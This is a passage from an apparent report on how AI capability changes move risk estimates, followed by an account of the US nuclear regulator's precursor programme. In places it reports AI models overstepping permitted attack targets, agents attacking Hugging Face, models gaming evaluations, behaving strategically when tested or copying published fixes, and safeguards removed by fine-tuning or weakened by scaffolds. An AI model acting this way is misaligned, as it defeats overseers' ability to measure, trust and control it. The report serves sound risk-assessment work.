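The evidence so far is mixed. In the cyber study, the simulated experts came close to the humans on step probabilities. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which language models produced useful starting estimates for statistical models, but on structured problems such as clinical classification. Another study they cite found that such estimates favoured well-documented subjects and varied from one AI model to another. None of this shows that the estimates of AI risk are accurate, because nobody has the true figures to compare them with. The human experts also disagree among themselves.

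Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than humans did, and that the gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI, while human estimates of how much AI would help varied more on the harder tasks. This is a problem for assessments in advance because the permission depends on the top of the range, where the simulated experts' estimates are most likely to be too low and least likely to show doubt. An assessor can't correct for this with a single factor, because the size of the gap depends on the difficulty of the task.

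The simulated experts are also the same kind of system as the ones they assess. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable AI models may recognise when they are taking part in an evaluation and then give biased or even strategic answers. An AI model might give a low estimate because its training data contain few examples of the threat, or because it favours the release of systems like itself, and an assessor would see the same low number either way. A model from a rival developer might have less reason to favour a particular result, but it was probably trained on much of the same text.

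Policymakers may also distrust AI estimates even where they match human ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining human and simulated experts, and putting the simulated ones through the same structured process of estimates and discussion as people. In an advance assessment, human experts should probably set the ceilings. Simulated experts could then check small updates well inside the range, where their estimates have been closest to human ones. An assessor could bring the human experts back as the total approaches the limit.

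## How far new models, scaffolds and fine-tuning move the risk

To set a sensible ceiling, margin or review date, a developer needs to know roughly how far each kind of change can move its risk estimate. If nearly all the movement comes from new releases, assessors can plan their work around launches. If much of it comes from better scaffolds, longer runs or fine-tuning, a risk model can go out of date between releases. The published measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of test scores, which risk models like those of Murray and colleagues take as input, so interpreting them as changes in risk requires some care.

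### New weights

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games give a fairly clean comparison between releases, because every model plays them through the same plain scaffold. A model must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

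The improvement from Sol to Astra looks much smaller on hacking tests. According to OpenAI figures listed by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, scores rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym. Because the same release multiplied one score by eight and another by 1.4, an assessor can't apply a single multiplier to a whole risk model and has to rerun the test behind each step in the model.

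New models seem to improve most on harder tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and also included AISI's earlier results on 71 hacking tasks. Later models solved more tasks on every test, and their gains on the hacking tasks were concentrated among the hardest ones. As the invented attack showed, gains on the hardest steps raise a risk model's total most.

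AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Updating a risk model after a release can therefore lower some of its figures.

A release can also change how a system behaves, which matters for risk models of AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI designed and ran this single test itself, so it is weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. But if the figures are even roughly right, an assessor who assumed Astra would overstep as often as Sol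 would have been badly wrong.

### New versions under the same name

Developers also change weights without announcing a new model. AISI tests hacking ability with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

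Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed that range.

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and their nine successes on The Last Ones were spread at random across the twenty attempts, the later one would lead by at least this much almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes chance a less likely explanation, and AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier capabilities can change meaningfully with later versions of a model.

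Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, so they test only one step of the invented attack, taking control. If that step's probability doubled along with the test result, from 0.2 to 0.4, expected successes would rise from one a year to two, above the 1.5 at which the developer had promised to reconsider public access.

Anthropic also rolled out the stronger version to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so outsiders could use it too. A developer that revises its risk model only when it launches a new product would have missed this change, but a configuration record that lists the exact version of the weights would have shown it.

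### Scaffolds

The most striking scaffold result also comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, or "harness", and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. The two scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both harnesses use the maximum setting, at 62.7% against 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

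OpenAI had already found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran Sol on the 25 public games with ARC Prize's official harness, then again with two settings changed so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of losing it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's explanation is that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work the game out again. This is plausible, though OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested.

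Assessors need to hold the scaffold fixed when they compare releases. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% against 7.8%, was between Astra with the adapter and Sol without it. An assessor who made the same comparison would credit the new weights with a gain that came partly from the adapter.

Gaps this large are unusual among well-developed scaffolds. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. They then repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Four of the models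 also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds were within five percentage points.

The exceptions depended on the model. The OpenCode scaffold trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat one of the other scaffolds by 14 points on the hardest tasks. So assessors can infer little about a scaffold's effect on one model from its effect on another.

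Other work finds the same pattern of modest gaps with a few very large ones:

| Study | What it held fixed and varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench* | Seven scaffolds for each of ten models, on 274 tasks of office and software work | Gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, and 39.2 for the tenth |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 under two scaffolds, on SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% and 55.4% |
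| Agents' Last Exam, as Liu and Han report it | Five scaffolds with one model, then twelve models with one scaffold | A spread of 4.9 points between scaffolds and 16.8 between models |

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps in their results may be due to chance. They also found that stronger models varied less between scaffolds. By contrast, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version of the model they tested, at least on certain tasks.

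These findings are consistent with each other if the big jumps come from fixing a scaffold that was holding the model back, and switching between competent scaffolds changes little. A comparison cited by Liu and Han supports this: the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A developer that tests its model with a poor scaffold should therefore expect outsiders to find much more ability later, whereas a new scaffold is less likely to reveal much more if the developer has already tested with several good ones.

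This makes configuration control more manageable. Popular scaffolds put out more than two releases a day, and nobody could reassess a risk model that often. But in another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, run with the same model, brought no significant gain and nearly doubled the amount of text processed.

More elaborate tools hardly help a capable model repair software if it already has a command line. This reassuring result may not extend to attack scaffolds, which probably have more room to improve than the mature scaffolds used for coding. The coding studies also don't test tools that let a model take a new step, such as accessing a live network.

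### Inference budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, to keep costs down. An attacker who cares about one target can let the system run for much longer. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models the same simple scaffold and far larger token budgets, let them answer repeatedly, and ran each task ten times. In half of those runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the largest budget testers commonly allow.

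| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

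The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Software tests barely moved because their usual budgets were already generous.

AISI found no such limit on hacking tasks, where all ten models it tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With a cap of 50 million, the same was true of tasks that take about 14 hours, according to AISI. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions by either version of Mythos Preview and missed the difference between them.

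This sevenfold gain in task length is about what six to eight months of new releases would bring with the small budget. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time for task length at 67 to 91 days with that budget, and a sevenfold gain is about 2.8 doublings. With the large budget, task length doubled every 40 to 50 days, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the six months between two scheduled reports, task length would grow about 16-fold if it doubled every 45 days, compared with about fivefold at the middle of the small-budget range. These trends rest on few models and few long tasks, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

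Most of this gain was available on the day of release to anyone willing to pay for it. When testers raised the cap, they learned that their earlier estimate had been too low, not that the risk had risen. The same is true of Astra's two scores on the same day. Developers can avoid many of these corrections by testing before release at the largest budget an attacker could afford, with the best scaffold they can build. They would have to repeat these tests for each new model, because a multiplier from an older model will probably be too small.

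More computing power at run time can also make up for a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power of a larger one needs about 25 times as much at run time to match it. Past a certain point, extra run-time computing power stops helping, so it can't close every gap between models. A trigger based on training compute would not account for this substitution.

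The effect of a larger compute budget probably differs between risk models. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a system can check its own work, such as by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds, and less where feedback is missing, slow or noisy. A person following laboratory advice, for example, may wait days to learn whether a step worked. So an assessor shouldn't apply a budget multiplier for hacking to biological weapons.

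### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Further training can change what a model can do and which requests it refuses, and a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tests capability and refusal separately in models with downloadable weights. It measures dangerous knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the toolkit records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability rather than the text it generates. A separate set of plainly dangerous requests measures how often the model complies.

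Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can raise the risk a great deal, even if the model learns nothing new. In the earlier example, safeguards that stopped three quarters of attackers reduced the estimate from four successes a year to 1.75. Removing them would return it to four. For downloadable weights, the developer should therefore set the safeguards' contribution to zero in the risk model from the start.

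Figures for how much fine-tuning adds to dangerous ability are less clear, partly because studies measure it together with other improvements. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) considers an attacker who divides a small budget between adapting an agent beforehand and running it for longer. With under $36 of compute, the attacker could raise performance on a hacking test by more than 40%. The result doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that an attacker can improve cheaply on the system a developer tested.

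Gains from fine-tuning can also depend on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. Assessors who test a fine-tuned model only in their own standard scaffold could therefore underestimate its capabilities.

Some developers try to measure these effects before release. One company's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, includes fine-tuning a model for the ability under test, connecting it to useful tools, and matching the effort to the resources of likely attackers. The assessment scored the framework 75% on this point because it didn't say how much the attackers could spend, for example on fine-tuning. A risk model needs that figure. If a developer has tested a model after $10,000 of further training, an outsider's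 $500 effort probably only needs to be logged, while a $1 million effort should prompt a new estimate.

Scaffolds can weaken safeguards too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside a scaffold that splits a job into parts and merges the results. The scaffold tended to have a worse effect on models that had scored higher for safety when asked directly. The correlation was moderate and only just statistically significant, and the study did not cover weapons or hacking. The paper predicts that such scaffolds will lose context a model needs to recognise a harmful request. If so, assessors will have to test refusals in the whole system and not only in a chat window.

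### Price

Price affects a risk model mainly by changing how many attempts a group can afford. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of hacking tasks capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on these tests, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100 on average. Halving the price of a run cuts that to $50 and lets a group with a fixed budget try twice as often.

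In the invented example, that would raise attempts from 100 to 200 a year and successes from one to two, but only if the cost of running the AI system had been holding attackers back. A ransomware gang that spends weeks on each victim is probably limited by its staff and its ability to collect payments, so paying $10 to run the system makes little difference to it. Amateurs, and criminals who attack thousands of people at once, are likely to respond more. None of these studies measured how many attacks people launch at different prices, so an assessor has to estimate this from incident data or ask experts.

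Cheaper tokens also allow longer runs. If the price fell to a twentieth, a run of 50 million tokens would cost what a run of 2.5 million costs now, and more people could afford the sevenfold increase in task length. A price cut can therefore raise both the probability of completing a hard step and the number of attempts, and the two effects multiply.

Scaffolds also affect cost. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost about $19,000, and 62.7% in one that cost $26,000. A developer that looked only at its own price list would have missed a saving like this.

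### From a test score to a probability of harm

None of these gains measures a rise in the probability of harm. ARC-AGI-3 consists of closed games with fixed rules, which ARC Prize says don't represent the complexity of the real world. The Last Ones looks much more like an attack, but it has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Against a company with a good security team, the rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 might mean a slightly higher chance of taking control, or the same chance.

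The experts who bridged this gap for Murray and colleagues gave answers of uneven quality. One gave the same estimate for every level of test difficulty. Another estimated a figure with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The experts may well be right on average, but a small movement along a curve drawn from their estimates is weak evidence that the risk has changed.

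The score also depends on the test conditions. The curve starts from the hardest task that an agent can solve in a single attempt, so a team that allowed 20 attempts or 20 times as many tokens would place the same AI model higher on the curve. Changing the conditions between two releases would look like a change in risk. Assessors could avoid this by using the same conditions for comparisons over time, and could run a second, more generous test to estimate what a determined attacker could do.

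Some tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. AISI's longest single hacking task takes a human 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

Test results can also mislead when a model recognises the test, as Jackson and colleagues warn. A model that holds back would look less capable than it is, and one that behaves better when it suspects an evaluation would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. The second effect could have influenced OpenAI's finding that Astra never overstepped its target. If newer models are better at spotting tests, that could account for part of an apparent improvement in behaviour, and the published percentages can't show how much.

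A model can also appear more capable than it is. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the software fault in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. A developer that tested a new release online and an old one offline could have mistaken copied answers for improved hacking ability.

### Responses to each kind of change

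A full revision makes sense when a change can affect several steps of the risk model at once or open a route that the model lacks. If the measured effect falls on one figure, assessors can re-estimate only that figure. If the difference between the old and new systems is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the old one, a log entry is enough, provided that logged changes still count towards the combined total in any test of materiality. The developer should therefore repeat its tests on an unchanged system at least once to measure that variation.

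The rows on fine-tuning, tools and price rely more on reasoning than on measurement, because there is less evidence for them than for checkpoints, scaffolds and budgets.

| Change | Risk-model parameter it affects | Response the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| New, more capable AI model | Every step probability, and how often the system oversteps its instructions | Full revision |
| New checkpoint under the same name | The same parameters | Full revision, unless repeated tests show no change |
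| Scaffold that removes a known handicap, such as lost memory | Steps that need long chains of actions | Re-estimation of the step |
| Routine update, or a swap between well-developed scaffolds | Usually none; sometimes running costs | Log entry, after a test with the current AI model |
| New tool | The step it helps with, or a new route to harm | Re-estimation of the step; full revision if it opens a new route |
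| Larger inference budget than the tests allowed | Hard steps on which the system can check its own progress | Re-estimation of the step |
| Price cut | Attempts per attacker, and the budget that attackers can afford | Re-estimation of attempts, and of hard steps after a large cut |
| Safeguard weakened or bypassed | Share of attackers who get help | Re-estimation of that share |
| Weights published, or fine-tuning opened to customers | Share of attackers who get help, and every step probability | Full revision |
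| Fine-tuning within the effort that earlier tests covered | None beyond the existing estimate | Log entry |

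## How nuclear regulators turn near misses into probabilities

Test scores can change the inputs to a risk model, but they can't show whether its estimates of harm were right. Reactor engineers have a similar problem, because core damage is too rare for them to check one plant's estimate by counting its accidents. The NRC therefore also studies near misses. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for events that completed only part of an accident sequence, called precursors, and calculates how likely each one was to end in core damage.

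### Origins

The idea came from a 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study by a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. The group recommended making more use of what happened at operating plants. It wanted analysts to treat precursors, as they appeared, in the same way as the study's hypothetical accidents, with peer review, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

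In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the accident severely damaged the core. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had opened nine times and then stuck in the same way, but that reactor survived. NRC analysts later estimated a one in a thousand chance that the Davis-Besse event would have ended in core damage.

The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). In January 1980, an official inquiry into Three Mile Island also called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

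Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reviewed the event reports for 1969 to 1979. The programme originally aimed to estimate an overall core damage frequency for US reactors, and NRC put the first result at between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per thousand reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident every two to six years. The estimate included the Three Mile Island accident.

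In September 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high, according to NRC (1983). The institute counted reactor-years into 1982 but left out any precursors after 1979, which lowers the rate no matter what happened in those years. It also allowed for safety improvements since the accidents, which is reasonable in a forecast but doesn't show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong. The institute's complaint that the event trees didn't match the plants' actual equipment was more serious, because every probability in the report depended on those trees.

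### Finding the events

Reactor owners must tell the NRC about certain events and faults in licensee event reports. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, have read about 100 to 200 of these a year recently. They keep a report for further analysis if it describes any of the following:

- an unplanned emergency shutdown with complications, such as control rods that fail to insert
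- a shutdown involving an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power or a burst pipe
- the failure of an important safety system or part of one
- an event to which the owner itself assigns a core damage probability of at least one in a million
- anything else that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage

This removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often dismiss a report with a quick calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. Analysts also drop cases in which the equipment was faulty but would still have worked, or was out of action for less time than the operating rules allow. At Calvert Cliffs in 2024, for example, a fault would have disabled an emergency generator for nine days when the rules allowed 14. The analyst still calculated a probability, which was about one in ten million.

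For many faults, the analyst can reuse the risk estimate from the NRC's inspection programme. But inspectors assess each of the owner's failings separately, while analysts in the precursor programme assess together all the problems that existed at the same time, including faults that were nobody's mistake and equipment that was out of service for routine maintenance.

An overlap between two faults can matter more than either fault alone. Suppose a generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for five days during that month, neither generator was available for those five days. Analysts search the plant's other event reports, going back at most a year, for overlaps like this.

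Analysts sometimes have to re-evaluate earlier faults when a plant reports a new one. In 2024 they had evaluated five reports of unavailable cooling and injection equipment at the South Texas nuclear plant when the owner reported a relief valve that might not have worked for a year. They re-evaluated the earlier faults together with the valve. The preliminary result was a three-in-a-million increase in the probability of core damage, enough to make the valve fault a precursor.

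Analysts also have to avoid counting maintenance twice when it overlaps with a failure, because NRC's models already allow for some maintenance. In one NRC example, the model gives a generator a 1.48% chance of being out for maintenance at any moment, or about 32 hours in three months. That allowance covers 15 hours of maintenance while the generator's twin was broken, but not seven days of it in a 15-day period, which the analyst must model separately.

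The search misses some events because plant owners don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several. Analysts therefore also rely on inspection reports and on colleagues who know the plant.

### Changing the plant's risk model to match the event

The NRC keeps its own PRA model for each plant, separate from the owner's. For a detailed analysis, the analyst changes a copy of this model to match what happened. Any event or failure that occurred gets a probability of 1. Equipment that worked or wasn't needed keeps its usual chance of failing.

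An invented example shows the effect. A plant has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing when outside power is lost, and a steam-driven pump that cools the core without them and fails 2% of the time. Outside power fails while one generator is under repair. The other starts, and nothing else goes wrong. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability that the core would have been damaged given the event that actually occurred, is

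1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

If both generators had been available, the probability of core damage would have been 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00005. Having one unavailable made core damage twenty times more likely. The remaining generator worked and the core was undamaged, but the calculation includes the chance that it would fail.

The analyst first leaves out any repairs the crew might have made, then considers which repairs or substitutes were realistic. The NRC accepts an alternative system only if the plant had the system, written procedures and trained operators when the event happened, and there was enough time to use it. This stops an owner from lowering the estimate with a remedy it thought of afterwards.

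A second analyst and a manager check the result. Since 2024, NRC has sent every precursor analysis to the plant's owner, who has 30 days to comment. Before that, it sent only those with a probability of at least one in 10,000. NRC (1999) reports that one of eleven potential precursors from 1998 fell below the threshold when analysts recalculated its probability after the owner commented.

### Two measures and their thresholds

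The CCDP applies when something has set an accident sequence going, such as a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power. Often nothing has, and the owner simply finds that a safety system would not have worked. In that case, NRC calculates the increase in core damage probability over the period of the fault:

increase = (core damage frequency with the fault − usual frequency) × duration.

For example, if a broken generator raises a plant's core damage frequency from 10 to 30 per million reactor-years and stays broken for 94 days, the added probability of core damage is 20 × 94/365, or about five in a million. A small fault that lasts a long time can therefore add as much risk as a serious fault that lasts a few hours. If a plant shuts down while equipment is faulty, analysts calculate both measures and report the higher.

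The same thresholds apply to both measures, apart from one exception.

| NRC's label | CCDP or increase in core damage probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in a million | NRC publishes the analysis and tracks the numbers |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 | NRC also tracks these separately |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 | NRC reports the event to Congress |

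The exception covers shutdowns and other events that could start an accident. Every shutdown carries some risk, even if all the safety equipment works, and in some plants' models a fairly ordinary shutdown can have a CCDP above one in a million. So since 1988, NRC has used a higher threshold for such plants. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, that threshold is the plant's own CCDP for an unrecoverable loss of the normal feedwater supply and the condenser, which together carry heat away from the reactor, while all safety equipment works.

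### The transformer fire at Waterford

On 21 March 2024 one of the main transformers at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire wrecked a second transformer, which should have supplied outside power to half of the plant's equipment, so an emergency generator had to power the safety equipment in that half. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

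A control fault then caused the valves that supply water to the steam generators to stop responding automatically to the shutdown, and too much water flowed in until operators cut it back by hand. This overcooled the reactor, and the coolant pressure fell far enough to trigger the signal for emergency injection. The pressure recovered before the emergency pumps injected any water.

The analyst found no other faults at the plant that overlapped with the fire. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a CCDP of six in a million, calculated by treating a shutdown and the loss of the second transformer as certain. This is below Waterford's own threshold of 18 in a million, so the event was not a precursor.

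That makes it awkward to compare plants. In July 2024 the first reactor at South Texas lost outside power, with a CCDP of four in a million. The event counted as a precursor, although its CCDP was lower than Waterford's. A plant with a higher threshold can have a worse event that never enters the statistics.

Waterford did have a much less dramatic precursor that year. In October an emergency generator failed a 24-hour test, and NRC judged that it had been unable to perform its function for 94 days. The owner filed no event report. Inspectors found the fault, and NRC gave it a preliminary rating of more than one in a million.

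### What the counts add up to

Owners submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Idaho's reviewers screened out 141, and analysts examined the other 24 and found that 16 were not precursors. The remaining eight reports produced nine precursors, because one described a fault that affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. The tenth precursor involved Waterford's generator. Six of the ten involved emergency generators or the ventilation of the rooms that house them. The series continues with the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which the NRC released in June.

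From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the others, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk. A year with ten minor generator faults can be much safer than a year with one bad loss of power.

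The small number of serious events also makes trends hard to detect. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for a trend over the decade and found only one, a fall at boiling-water reactors that just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the nine tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 37% of the time. There were 16 generator precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, but that group showed no significant trend.

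Hunter concludes from the lack of rising trends that owners' risk management and NRC's oversight remain effective. The data are consistent with that, but with only two important precursors in ten years, a moderate rise in serious events would be hard to detect.

### Davis-Besse and the significant precursors

The most recent event above one in a thousand was at Davis-Besse in 2002. Coolant had leaked through cracks in the nozzles where the control rods enter the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the coolant had eaten through the steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining in places.

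The NRC's analysis combined this with other faults found at different times. If the lid had burst, emergency pumps would have had to keep the core covered, first with water from a tank and later with water collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. Debris might have blocked the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while drawing water from it. In the analysis, the faults together raised the probability of core damage by six in a thousand.

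Analyzing the lid and the sump separately would have understated the danger of the combination, because each analysis would have assumed that the other part was in good condition. The combined result is still uncertain, since failure records for pumps and valves give little guidance on how long a corroded lid will hold.

The 2024 programme description lists 57 significant precursors since 1969, leaving out the Three Mile Island accident because it damaged the core. Seven of the 57 happened at Davis-Besse. The table shows a few significant precursors, with a recent ordinary one for comparison.

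| Event | What happened | CCDP or increase |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | A candle used to check for air leaks started a fire that disabled emergency cooling | 4 in 10 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Instruments lost power and gave false readings, and the steam generators boiled dry | 3 in 10 |
| Salem, 1983 | The breakers that shut down the reactor automatically failed twice in three days | 5 in 1,000 |
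| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Corroded vessel lid, with possible failures of the sump and pumps | 6 in 1,000 |
| South Texas, July 2024 | Loss of outside power | 4 in a million |

All but four of the 57 happened before 1987. NRC thinks safety has improved a great deal since then, and the drop is so large that some of it must be real. But NRC cautions that the early counts could be too high or too low. Until 1992 analysts used simplified calculations, which may have overstated the risk of some early events. The old screening rules, however, typically ignored the failure of one of several redundant units, so the counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low.

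### Corrections to the plant models

*Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that events before a major accident can turn out to have been warnings, either because they revealed a cause nobody had recognised or because they showed that a known cause was more likely than people thought. A precursor programme can use both kinds of warning to correct a risk model before an accident happens.

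Each detailed analysis compares the event with NRC's model of the plant. If the model can't represent what happened, the analyst changes it and passes the lesson on to the staff who maintain the models. NRC's examples include links between failures with a common cause, operators' recovery actions, supporting systems missing from the model, and other ways of keeping the core cool. Plant owners also receive the analysis and can compare it with their own PRAs, and the discussion sometimes brings the two closer together.

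If two breakers each fail independently 1% of the time, both will fail on average once in 10,000 demands. At Salem, both automatic breakers stuck on two occasions because the same part was binding in each. An analyst who had multiplied the two failure rates would have had to replace the product with a much higher probability of joint failure.

The recent reports show fewer signs of this kind of learning. Hunter reports no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood or impact of accident sequences in the decade to 2024. The models may now cover most of what goes wrong. The finding may also partly reflect how the search was done, since most of the screening criteria name events and systems that analysts already know to be important.

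### Adding up near misses

The programme began as a way to estimate how often reactors suffer core damage, and researchers still use it for this. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the basic method. Instead of adding up the accident sequences in a PRA, analysts add up the CCDPs of the events that actually happened and divide by the years of operation:

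core damage frequency ≈ sum of CCDPs ÷ reactor-years.

Regulators can estimate the rate of severe core damage by adding up the probability that each near miss would have led to it. This is attractive because a few hundred near misses contain more information than a handful of accidents. But Johnson and Rasmuson showed in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (1996) that the sum overestimates the rate.

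An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose each reactor loses outside power once every ten years on average, its only backup is out of action 1% of the time, and the core is damaged whenever both fail at once. The true frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, so we should expect an average of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years.

In those 1,000 years, outside power fails about 100 times. Each failure has a CCDP of 0.01, which adds up to 1. The backup is also out of action for a total of ten years, when power failures occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, which adds nearly another 1. The sum is about 2 because the analyst has counted the same sequence twice, once through the power failures and once through the backup outages. If the expected accident is also counted, with a CCDP of 1, the total rises to about 3. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a CCDP of 1, and Wheatley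 and colleagues warn that this leads to overcounting.

The thresholds, by contrast, lower the total. They exclude Waterford's transformer fire, whose probability of six in a million fell below the plant's threshold, and the many faults below one in a million.

Several statisticians have proposed estimators meant to improve on the simple sum, including Vicki Bier, who published on the subject in 1993. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared the simple sum with Bier's estimator and two others, one by Cooke and Goossens and one by Abramson, on the precursors of 1990 to 1993. Because nobody knows the true core damage frequency, the paper could compare the estimators only with each other and could not measure their errors. The case for any of them therefore rests on theory.

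### Why the sum is not an independent check

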